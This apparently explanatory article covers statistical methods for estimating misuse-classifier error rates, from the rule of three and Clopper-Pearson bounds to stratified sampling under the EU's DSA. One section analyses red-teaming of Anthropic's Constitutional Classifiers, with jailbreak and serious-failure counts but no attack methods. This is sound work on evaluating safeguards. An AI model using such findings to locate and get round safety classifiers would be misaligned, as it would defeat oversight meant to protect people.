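# Estimating the error rates of harm-category classifiers from limited labelled data

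## Harm-category classifiers and how their errors are counted

A misuse classifier decides whether a text is harmful and, often, which kind of harm it involves. AI companies run these classifiers on what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back, and online platforms run them on posts and messages. All of them miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones. To find out how often, people label a sample of texts by hand and compare their labels with the classifier's. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so the sample is a tiny fraction of the traffic. The statistical problem is how much we can learn about the error rate on millions of texts from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples.

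Harm-category classifiers differ considerably in their outputs. The safeguard models in *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, label a prompt or response as safe, controversial or unsafe, and may then assign a harm category to anything not labelled safe. Microsoft's content filter grades each of four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity. The seven-category classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards of a public standard, MLCommons AILuminate, so that each class has enough training examples, but self-harm, which is kept separate, still has too few. The default policy of *SingGuard* (2026) has 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risk types.

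In the safety checks that OpenAI describes to developers, a failed check stops the request before any text reaches the user, and a user can lose all access to the model after a high-confidence violation. A wrong flag therefore harms a different person from a missed violation, which is the main reason for counting the two errors separately.

### A worked example

An invented policy has four harm categories (weapons, fraud, self-harm and hate) and a fifth class, "benign". A platform draws 10,000 messages at random, has experts label all of them, and runs its classifier on the same messages. The table below, a confusion matrix, has a row for each true class and a column for each class the classifier assigned.

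| True category | Weapons | Fraud | Self-harm | Hate | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Fraud | 0 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Hate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 11 | 30 |
| Benign | 30 | 70 | 18 | 80 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 45 | 99 | 24 | 100 | 9,732 | 10,000 |

Correct decisions lie on the diagonal. The 234 messages off it are errors, giving an overall error of 2.34% and an accuracy of 97.66%. The classifier passed 30 of the 100 harmful messages as benign, so its miss rate is 30% and its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flagged, is 70%. It put six of the 70 harmful messages it flagged in the wrong harm category, and these count as errors overall but not as misses. It also flagged 198 of the 9,900 benign messages, a false-positive rate of 2%. Only 70 of the 268 messages it flagged were harmful,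 so its precision is 26%.

A program that calls every message benign would misclassify the 100 harmful messages and no others. Its accuracy would be 99%, higher than the real classifier's, even though it catches none of the harmful messages. Prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful, is only 1% here, so overall accuracy mostly measures how a classifier treats the other 99%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, warns against accuracy for this reason whenever one class is rare.

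Precision also depends on prevalence. Suppose recall stays at 70% and the false-positive rate at 2%, but only 10 messages in 10,000 are harmful. The classifier then flags 7 harmful messages and about 200 benign ones, so its precision drops from 26% to about 3%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the texts are harmful is therefore a very poor guide to precision in live traffic.

Prevalence depends on what the label describes. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models, and at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. A classifier for harmful prompts and a classifier for harmful responses therefore have different base rates, even on the same traffic. When the study scored existing guard models on its own labels, their precision was at most 0.50.

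When there are several categories, each gets its own two-by-two table, with that category counted as positive and everything else as negative. In the example, the self-harm table has 5 true positives, 5 false negatives and 19 false positives. Anglin points out that the sample size for recall is the number of positive cases, not the number of labelled texts. The platform labelled 10,000 messages, but only ten of them count towards its estimate of self-harm recall.

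### From a sample to a certificate

The true error rate p is the probability that the classifier errs on a text drawn at random from the population of interest. Nobody can observe p, but a labelled sample of n examples with x errors gives the estimate x/n. Each of the rates above can be estimated the same way, using a different population. For the miss rate, n is the number of harmful texts in the sample and x is the number of those that the classifier passed.

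The standard theory for inferring p from the estimate assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes this as the theory's only unverifiable assumption, and all the results that follow depend on it. The examples must also form a held-out set, meaning that nobody used them to train or choose the classifier. Under these conditions, the classifier makes an error on each example independently with probability p, so the number of errors, x, follows a binomial distribution.

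A certificate is an upper bound on p, computed from the sample by a rule that fails with probability at most δ. The simplest case is a sample without a single error. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent examples all come out right is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean sample very unlikely, so a clean sample is evidence against a large p. The certificate keeps every p for which a clean sample would still have had a chance of at least δ, and reports the largest of them:

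(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.05, a clean sample of 10 bounds the error rate at 26%, and a clean sample of 100 bounds it at just under 3%. Getting the bound below 1% requires a clean sample of at least 299, the smallest n for which 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. The bound is about 3/n, because 1 − δ^(1/n) is never more than ln(1/δ)/n and ln(20) is very nearly 3.

Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. Researchers can also use the exact formula to plan a trial. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, consider an add-on treatment for patients on a chemotherapy drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of them. If seven patients receive the add-on and all keep their hearing, that is enough to conclude, with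 90% confidence, that the rate of hearing loss with it is below 31%.

The 299 examples are a minimum, and a classifier that is good enough can easily fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, still makes at least one error in 299 examples about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence level describes how the rule performs over many repeated samples, with the computed bound falling below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not give a 95% probability that this classifier errs on fewer than 1% of texts. Calculating that probability would require a prior distribution over error rates.

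When the sample does contain errors, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. In words, it is the largest error rate at which a sample with x or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. In symbols, it is the largest p such that

Σ (j = 0 to x) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) ≥ δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. With x = 0 the sum has one term and the earlier formula returns. One error among 299 examples raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and a tester who expects one error and still wants to certify 1% should plan for 473 examples. In the worked example, 30 misses among 100 harmful messages certify a miss rate of at most 38%. For self-harm alone, 4 misses among 10 certify only that it is at most 70%.

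Many evaluations use a simpler interval from the normal approximation, x/n plus or minus about two standard errors. This interval is unreliable when errors are rare, which is where it matters most for safety testing. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the classifier were known to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for tests of language models, simulated samples of 100 examples and found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In Anglin's simulations, coverage sometimes fell to 60% or lower when there were fewer than 50 examples and the rate was near 0 or 1.

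Both recommend other intervals for routine use, such as the Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval, partly because Clopper-Pearson tends to be wider than necessary. That is sensible advice for reporting a benchmark score. For a certificate, Clopper-Pearson is the better choice despite its extra width, because it guarantees its coverage at every true error rate and the narrower intervals do not.

### Why one per cent can cost 299 examples or 18,445

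Hoeffding's inequality takes another route. It limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums; for n examples that each count as 0 (correct) or 1 (error), it becomes

P(|x/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an estimate within one percentage point of the true error rate at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 18,445, about sixty times the 299 used in the clean-sample test.

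Both figures are correct, but people quote one where they need the other because both come with "one per cent" and "95%". The smaller figure is for an upper bound on the error rate of a classifier that made no errors in the sample. The larger is for an estimate that is accurate in both directions, whatever the classifier's error rate. Most of the difference comes from variance. Observed error rates vary less between samples when the true rate is near zero than when it is near 50%, but Hoeffding's inequality always allows for the worst case. For a sample of 299 with no errors, it gives an upper bound of 7.1%, while the exact calculation gives 1%. If a tester knew beforehand that the error rate was around 5%, the normal approximation would give a sample size of roughly 1,800 for a one-point margin.

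The two methods give more similar results when the error rate is further from zero. Langford gives the example of a classifier that makes 38 errors in 100 examples. At 90% confidence, the square-root formula gives an interval from 26% to 50%, and the exact binomial calculation gives an interval from 30% to 47%. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for planning, when nothing is known about p, and for quantities that are not simple counts of errors. For a low error rate and a finished sample, the exact bound is better, and a computer can calculate it immediately.

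### Testing a classifier and bounding a trained one

Everything so far concerns a fixed classifier tested on fresh examples. Many theoretical papers instead use a classifier's error on its training data to bound its true error. This generalisation bound has to be looser than a bound from fresh examples, because training selects the classifier for doing well on the training data.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate classifiers, perhaps one model at 1,000 different settings, and picks one that makes no errors on a labelled sample. Any single bad candidate had only a small chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 would do so by luck can be much larger. To account for this, the team can divide δ among the candidates before looking at the data, so that each gets 0.05/1,000. Certifying an error rate below 1% then takes 986 examples with no errors, instead of the 299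 needed for a single candidate. Langford presents the general version as the Occam's razor bound, which allows unequal shares as long as the team fixes them in advance.

A neural network has continuous parameters, so there is no finite list of candidate classifiers to count. The PAC-Bayes bound replaces the count with a measure of how far training moved a probability distribution over classifiers from its starting point. The bound strictly covers only a randomised version of the network, which draws a new classifier for each decision. Other generalisation bounds contain a term that grows with the number of classes k. According to Langford, only a small fraction of the work on generalisation bounds had proved useful on real learning problems.

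Error bounds computed from the training data need no separate test set. This helps when harmful examples are scarce, because labels used for testing cannot improve the classifier. But for anyone who already has a finished classifier and can pay for fresh labels, a held-out test is simpler and nearly always gives a tighter bound. The test works for a model of any size, trained by any method, as long as its builders fixed the model before they saw the test examples. It is easy to break this condition by accident. If a team studies its errors on the held-out set, moves the threshold and reports the new score on the same set, it has started to train on that set, and the 299-example certificate no longer applies.

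Even a properly held-out test depends on five conditions that deployed classifiers seldom fully meet. First, errors must be common enough to measure. Certifying an error rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 examples with no errors. Second, there must be a single rate to measure, but a policy with 27 categories has 27 miss rates. Third, the examples must be independent, and fifty messages from one author usually carry less information than fifty from different authors. Fourth, the labels must be correct, because a labeller's mistake looks the same in the table as a classifier's mistake. Fifth, the population must stay as it was when the sample was taken, but users who learn what a filter blocks have good reason to write something else.

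## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: measuring rates close to zero

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs classifiers called Constitutional Classifiers on its models' conversations to stop the models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name comes from the "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content that a language model uses to write the classifiers' training examples. Anthropic has published figures for how much ordinary traffic the classifiers block and how often paid testers get past them. Both error rates are close to zero, where the usual statistical approximations are least accurate.

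### Nineteen conversations in 5,000

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports its two best-known results for different systems. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works on nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The second result comes from a later version that guarded only against chemical weapons. Adding its classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 conversations.

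The published error bars are 95% Wald intervals, which use the normal approximation. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on how the two refusal rates are compared. If they came from independent samples, an increase of this size would not be significant whenever the unguarded model refused more than about 0.75% of conversations. But both systems seem to have handled the same 5,000 conversations. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the interval for paired data should come from the differences within pairs, so only the conversations that one system refused and the other answered matter. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, chance would not plausibly explain the increase, and the exact interval for the rate of added refusals is 0.23% to 0.59%.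 If the model's own refusals vary from run to run, the 19 might instead be the net result of 70 refusals added and 51 removed, which would not be significant.

### What an unlabelled flag rate can show

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the next generation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and replies with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt. They later added a first-stage check that uses very little compute. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran the final system in shadow deployment on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Sampling error is surely negligible over a month of traffic, so the difficulty is in interpreting this rate.

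Write π for prevalence, R for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)f.

Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed 0.05%. The second term is the share of all traffic that is both benign and flagged, so the classifier would have wrongly blocked at most one query in 2,000. This bound requires no labels. If less than 1% of queries are harmful, f itself is at most 0.0505%.

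Misses make up a share π(1 − R) of the traffic, which does not appear in the equation. If a classifier flags 500 of a million queries, those 500 might be the only harmful ones, in which case it made no mistakes. It might also have caught nothing, if all 500 were harmless and another 500 harmful queries went through. A program that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate and a miss rate of 99.95%. A flag rate constrains misses only when combined with an outside estimate of prevalence. For example, if 0.2% of queries were harmful, a classifier that flags 0.05% could have caught at most a quarter of them.

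Anthropic's second announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The figure is correct as an upper bound on that rate, but using it as an estimate assumes that practically every flag was a mistake. Anthropic also reports an 87% improvement, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues list a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation in their comparison of the systems, which would make the improvement about 32%. The same comparison includes two intermediate designs with lower refusal rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

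Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%, but their methods suggest several causes. They measured their own re-implementation, with a constitution that covered all four types of weapon, in its first week on live traffic. They set its thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, whereas the 2025 rules had allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. The units also differ, because the 2025 figure is a share of conversations, and a long conversation gives a classifier many chances to refuse. Chance may also explain some of the gap. If the 2025 increase was not significantly different from zero, its 95% interval contained both 0 and 0.38, and therefore 0.073.

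A more recent change is hard to interpret for the same reason. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, and "fallbacks", in which a flagged request goes to a less capable model, dropped by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) presents this as a large reduction in false positives. Most of the flags that disappeared probably were false positives, since the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. But a less sensitive classifier would also cause fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

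### Intervals for one, two, five and thirteen failures

Red-teaming does provide evidence about misses, because the testers know they are asking for forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues ran one bounty campaign for each of the four systems, with eight forbidden questions per campaign. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability", here called a serious failure, when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model provides. They divided the number of serious failures by the number of queries because the campaigns differed in size.

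With so many queries and so few failures, the binomial distribution is practically the same as a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter μ, the expected number of failures. The exact 95% interval works like the Clopper-Pearson bound, but with a limit at each end and 2.5% for each. The final system had one failure in 198,000 queries. The upper limit is the μ at which a count of 0 or 1 has a probability of only 2.5%:

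e^(−μ) (1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 5.57.

The lower limit is the μ at which a count of 1 or more has a probability of 2.5%:

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.025.

Dividing both limits by 198 gives an interval from 0.0001 to 0.028 serious failures per thousand queries. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one. The table shows the same type of interval for each of the four systems, next to two common approximations. All rates are per thousand queries.

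| System | Serious failures | Queries | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 0.0109 to 0.0320 | 0.0085 to 0.0289 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 0.0024 to 0.0323 | −0.0034 to 0.0211 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 0.0038 to 0.0206 | 0.0011 to 0.0165 |
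| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 0.0009 to 0.0286 | −0.0048 to 0.0149 |

Two of the Wald intervals include negative failure rates. Bowyer and colleagues give the condition for this, which in a large sample is a count below 3.84, so one, two or three failures always produce a negative lower limit. A negative limit can be replaced with zero, but a more serious fault is that the upper limit is too low. For the final system, it is only about half the exact one. If the true rate produces an average of one failure per campaign, 37% of campaigns will have none, and their Wald interval will run from zero to zero. Overall, the interval will contain the true rate in only 63% of campaigns. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, has the same defect, because resampling a set of zeros can only yield more zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026)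 notes this in a study of language-model comparisons.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at the true rate rather than the observed one. Its upper limits in the table are almost the same as the exact ones, but its lower limits are higher, and after a single failure the lower limit is too high to rely on. If the true rate implied an average of 0.17 failures per campaign, about 16% of campaigns would have at least one failure, and in all of those the Wilson interval would lie entirely above the true rate. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), on safeguards for agents with unreliable perception, uses the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for this reason.

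One drawback of the exact interval is that its limits jump whenever a new event occurs, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with rare harmful outputs. One more failure against the final system would have raised its upper limit from 0.028 to 0.036. The choice of method matters much less with larger counts. For a classifier that finds 264 of 300 relevant texts, Anglin calculates a Wald interval for recall of 84.3% to 91.7% and a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%.

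### Why the ranking is unresolved

The final system has the lowest observed rate and the previous generation the highest. To test whether the difference could be luck, suppose that the two have the same true rate. Each of their 14 failures would then fall in the final system's campaign with probability 198/893, or 22%, its share of the queries. The chance that at most one of the 14 does so is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

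If the new system were no better than the old one, a result at least this favourable would still occur about one time in seven. This probability is very sensitive to single failures. It would have been 0.04 with no failures against the final system and 0.32 with two. Similarly, if testers had found one failure against the exchange classifier instead of two, its rate would have been 0.0044 and it would have ranked first.

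Pooling the campaigns gives mild evidence that the new design is better. The three newer systems, which all use exchange classifiers, together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The same one-sided test gives a probability of about 0.045. This evidence is weaker if the grouping was chosen after seeing the counts, and it doesn't show whether the three newer systems differ from one another.

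These calculations treat queries as independent, which overstates how much evidence the data provide, since one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea and testers adapt as they learn. The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals do not account for. In the last two, queries no longer used up testers' credits, the organisers supplied sample questions with marking schemes, and four of the eight target questions were new. Queries that use no credits may encourage casual attempts and so lower the failure rate per query, while better guidance may raise it. The query totals include queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a filter intended to remove people using the programme for something else. This filter depends on the classifier under test, so changing the classifier can change the query total as well as the number of failures.

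Cunningham and colleagues also offer discovery times as evidence. The one serious failure against the final system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four campaigns. Minimum times depend on the number of failures, and the minimum of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time drawn from the same distribution. If discovery times were exponential with a mean of 30 hours, the expected minimum of 13 would be a little over two hours. Mean times avoid this problem, and the mean for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final system's 30.

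Their tests on recorded attacks have much larger counts. They ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best version of the low-compute first-stage check, a linear probe on the protected model's internal activations. That is nearly a hundred successes, so the exact interval runs only from about 1.1% to 1.7%. Combining the probe with a small separate classifier worked better than either alone. The researchers rightly excluded testers whose exchanges had been used to train the classifiers. However, they chose the weights for the combination on the test set, so its result is not properly held-out, although equal weights did nearly as well. Recorded attacks are also an easier test than live ones, because nobody revises them after a refusal.

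### No universal jailbreaks found

No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count as successes. For a count of zero in n queries, the two-sided counterpart of the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n, or 0.019 per thousand for 198,000 queries. The previous generation had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, or 0.006 per thousand, well below this limit. If both systems had the same rate of universal jailbreaks per query, there would be a 37% chance that all four occurred in the older system's testing.

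*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts medical statisticians' long-standing warning against reading zero events as zero risk, and the history of these classifiers supports that warning. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the 2025 prototype in 3,000 hours, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one per 1,000 hours. When Anthropic then opened a different version to the public for a week, participants found one in about 3,700 hours, well below that limit. Bounty testers also found no attack on the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The upper limit from the bounty campaign did not apply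 to them because they were a different population from the bounty testers.

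## The EU's error-rate reporting rule and the cost of estimating recall

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content. Under Article 15(1)(e), the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated systems. Most platforms report once a year. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months and break the figures down by official language. Micro and small firms below that threshold are exempt.

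### What platforms have to report

The Act does not define accuracy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the format of the reports, partly addresses this. Its template, compulsory since July 2025, has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, and platforms must explain how they calculated each figure. But the regulation sets no minimum sample size, requires no confidence interval and does not specify who decides whether a post was truly a violation.

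The instructions also limit all three figures to "automatically removed content", which, taken literally, makes two of them redundant. A set of removed posts contains no missed violations, so recall within it is always 100%, and accuracy is the same as precision. To report a meaningful recall figure, a platform has to examine posts it did not remove.

The first reports to follow the template came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). They are hard to compare. Maynard, in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View*, points out that the figures are self-reported and that each platform decides for itself what counts as hate speech or any other category.

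TikTok's figures show how much a reported accuracy rate depends on its definition. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%, up slightly from 99.12%. For the second half, Social Media Today reported that the company said 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions had been "confirmed as correct". The two rates may not be comparable, because the second is a precision and the first may be something else. The second report also covered comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and counted 112 million removals, compared with about 28 million in the first. If the 97.6% applies to all the automated removals, roughly 2.5 million of them were mistakes. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many violations the system missed.

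Appeals provide evidence of moderation errors without extra labelling. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. The error rate across all decisions may differ, because people whose posts clearly broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Decisions that nobody appealed can also be wrong. Davy makes this point about precision in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* and calls the accuracy figures published before the new template "essentially meaningless".

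### Accuracy as precision and recall

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argued for precision and recall when the Commission's draft template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". Their technical reason is that accuracy is a weak measure when violations are rare, as in the worked example.

Their legal argument begins with the AI Act, another EU law that requires accuracy without defining it. The Act grew out of expert guidelines, which state that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application and mention false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that "accuracy" in the DSA can also mean whichever measure suits the purpose. They then connect precision and recall to rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Every wrongly removed post interferes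 with somebody's freedom of expression, so precision reflects how well a platform respects that freedom. Recall reflects how well the platform protects people from discrimination, since every discriminatory post that stays up is a failure to protect them. A platform can trade precision for recall, or the reverse, by moving its classifier's threshold, and a single combined score would not show which one it had favoured.

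The link between recall and discrimination applies well to hate speech but not to phishing or counterfeit goods, which the DSA also covers. But the case for recall does not depend much on this link, because a law intended to reduce illegal content needs some measure of how much a platform fails to catch.

The template has since settled the choice of metric, at least on paper, but not the ground truth, which is the standard for judging whether a decision is right or wrong. Labellers could judge decisions against the law, but they would then need usable definitions of offences that differ between member states. They could instead use the platform's own terms and conditions, which moderators already apply. This would be closer to current practice, since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission.

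The rule also does not specify the population, so a platform could measure recall over everything visible on its service or only over posts that users have reported. The second option is easier, but it leaves out every violation that nobody reported. Wei and colleagues suggest that counting views may make more sense than counting posts for a service such as Snapchat, where most content is not public. All of these choices can change the reported recall without any change in the classifier.

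### Why recall costs more than precision

To estimate precision, a platform takes a random sample of the posts it removed and has people check them. Even in the worst case, 385 labels are enough for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The main difficulty is judging the posts, because many are borderline.

Recall also depends on how many violations the platform missed. The platform can estimate the number of violations it removed by multiplying its removals by its precision. To count the ones it missed, it must search the posts it left up, nearly all of which are harmless. Let p be the share of those posts that are violations, here called the residual prevalence. Wei and colleagues call it the false negative rate, but that name more often means the miss rate, the share of all violations that the platform missed. Multiplying p by the number of posts left up gives the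 number of missed violations.

An estimate of p must be accurate relative to p itself. If one post in 1,000 is a missed violation, a margin of one percentage point is useless, because it allows for ten times as many misses or none at all. Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20% of p, with 95% confidence. Under the normal approximation, the margin of error for n random labels is 1.96 standard errors, so the requirement is

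1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.2p, which gives n = (1.96/0.2)² (1 − p)/p ≈ 96(1 − p)/p.

Such a sample contains np missed violations on average, or about 96 when p is small. The rarer these violations are, the more harmless posts the labellers must read to find that many. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

| Residual prevalence | Labels for ±20% | Labels for ±10% | Labels for ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
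| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 4.1% | 2,247 | 8,986 | 35,942 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

In the worked example, the classifier passed 9,732 messages, of which 30 were harmful. Estimating that proportion to within 20% would take about 31,000 labels, three times as many as the platform collected.

Wei and colleagues' annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour. At that speed, 95,941 labels take 160 hours, which a large platform can easily afford. But the EU has 24 official languages, and if the residual prevalence were 0.1% in each, a separate estimate for each language would bring the total to 2.3 million labels for a single classifier. A platform needs fewer labels if it only needs a certificate for missed content rather than an estimate.

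### A keyword filter with 95% accuracy

To test cheaper methods against a known answer, Wei and colleagues used CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites. At least ten people rated each comment, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. The researchers set aside 100,000 comments for training and used the other 1.7 million to represent the platform's traffic. About 100,000 of these 1.7 million, or 5.9%, were toxic.

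Their moderation system was a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic, for a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of 94.1%.

Of the comments that the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic. An estimate within 20% of that figure puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%, precise enough to show that the filter misses most toxic comments. Getting such an estimate with simple random sampling takes 2,247 labels. Wei and colleagues then examined how far stratified sampling could reduce that number.

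### Stratified sampling step by step

Stratified sampling concentrates the labelling where misses are likely. A scoring model estimates how likely each remaining post is to be a violation. The auditors sort the posts by score and divide them into bins of equal size, called quantile bins. They label a small random pilot sample from each bin to see how mixed it is. They then label more posts from the mixed bins and only a few from bins where practically every post is harmless, since another label there would almost certainly be the same as the last.

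The rule that minimises the variance for a fixed total gives each bin h a number of labels proportional to

N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

where N_h is the number of posts in the bin and p_h the share that are violations. Nobody knows p_h in advance, so the auditors use the pilot estimate. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless post to each pilot, so that a bin with no violations in its pilot still receives labels. Finally, the auditors combine the results:

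estimate of p = Σ (N_h/N) × (share of violations among the labels from bin h),

where N is the total number of posts.

The table shows an invented case with four equal bins and an overall residual prevalence of 4%. The last column shows how the rule above divides 1,190 labels among the bins, using the true prevalences.

| Bin | True share of violations | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.1% | 67 |
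| Second | 0.4% | 133 |
| Third | 1.5% | 257 |
| Highest scores | 14% | 733 |

These 1,190 labels give the same 20% margin as about 2,300 random ones. About 107 of them, or 9%, would be violations, more than twice the true prevalence of 4%, because the riskiest bin is deliberately oversampled. Weighting each bin by its size instead of its number of labels corrects for this, so the expected estimate is 4%.

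The model's scores affect only which posts people review. People label a random sample from every bin and decide which posts are violations. If the scores were noise, every bin would have the same 4% prevalence, and stratification would save no labels, but it would not bias the estimate. If the scores separated violations perfectly from harmless posts, one label per bin would be enough. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, show that stratified estimates of a classifier's accuracy are unbiased and derive the rule for allocating labels among bins. In some of their tests, stratification reduced the number of labels needed by up to 60%.

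The estimate is exactly unbiased only if the number of labels per bin does not depend on the labels themselves. With a pilot it does depend on them, because a bin whose pilot happens to contain few violations receives fewer further labels to correct the error. The combined estimate therefore tends to be slightly low. The effect is usually small, and auditors can remove it by leaving the pilot labels out of the final estimate. When violations are rare, a bigger problem is that the sample from a bin may contain none. In the invented case, 67 labels from the lowest bin would contain no violation about 94% of the time. The usual variance formula then gives that bin zero variance, as if it were certain to contain no violations. The Wald interval has the same fault after zero failures.

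In the CivilComments simulation, the best practical method needed about 940 labels, 58% fewer than random sampling. It used eight quantile bins, 50 pilot labels per bin and scores from RoBERTa, a language model that Wei and colleagues had trained on toxic comments. Much simpler scores, based only on which words a comment contained, required 1,242 labels, still fewer than random sampling. If the auditors had known the best bins and allocation in advance, they would have needed only 353 labels with RoBERTa's scores. The pilot's 400 labels account for much of the difference between 353 and 940. More bins mean a larger pilot, and the worst combinations of settings were no better than random sampling.

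The 940 labels do not include those used to train RoBERTa, which came from the 100,000 comments set aside at the start. That is far more than the number of labels the method saved. A platform that already has a trained model and old moderation decisions can leave the training labels out of its count, but an outside auditor with neither cannot.

### Personal attacks on Reddit

Wei and colleagues also tested the method on real moderation, estimating the recall of moderators' removals of personal attacks in six subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) in December 2022. Their scoring model was trained on a different subreddit, r/changemyview. They labelled 400 visible comments in each of the six subreddits, 50 from each of eight bins. A second person labelled 100 comments and agreed with the original labels on 96.

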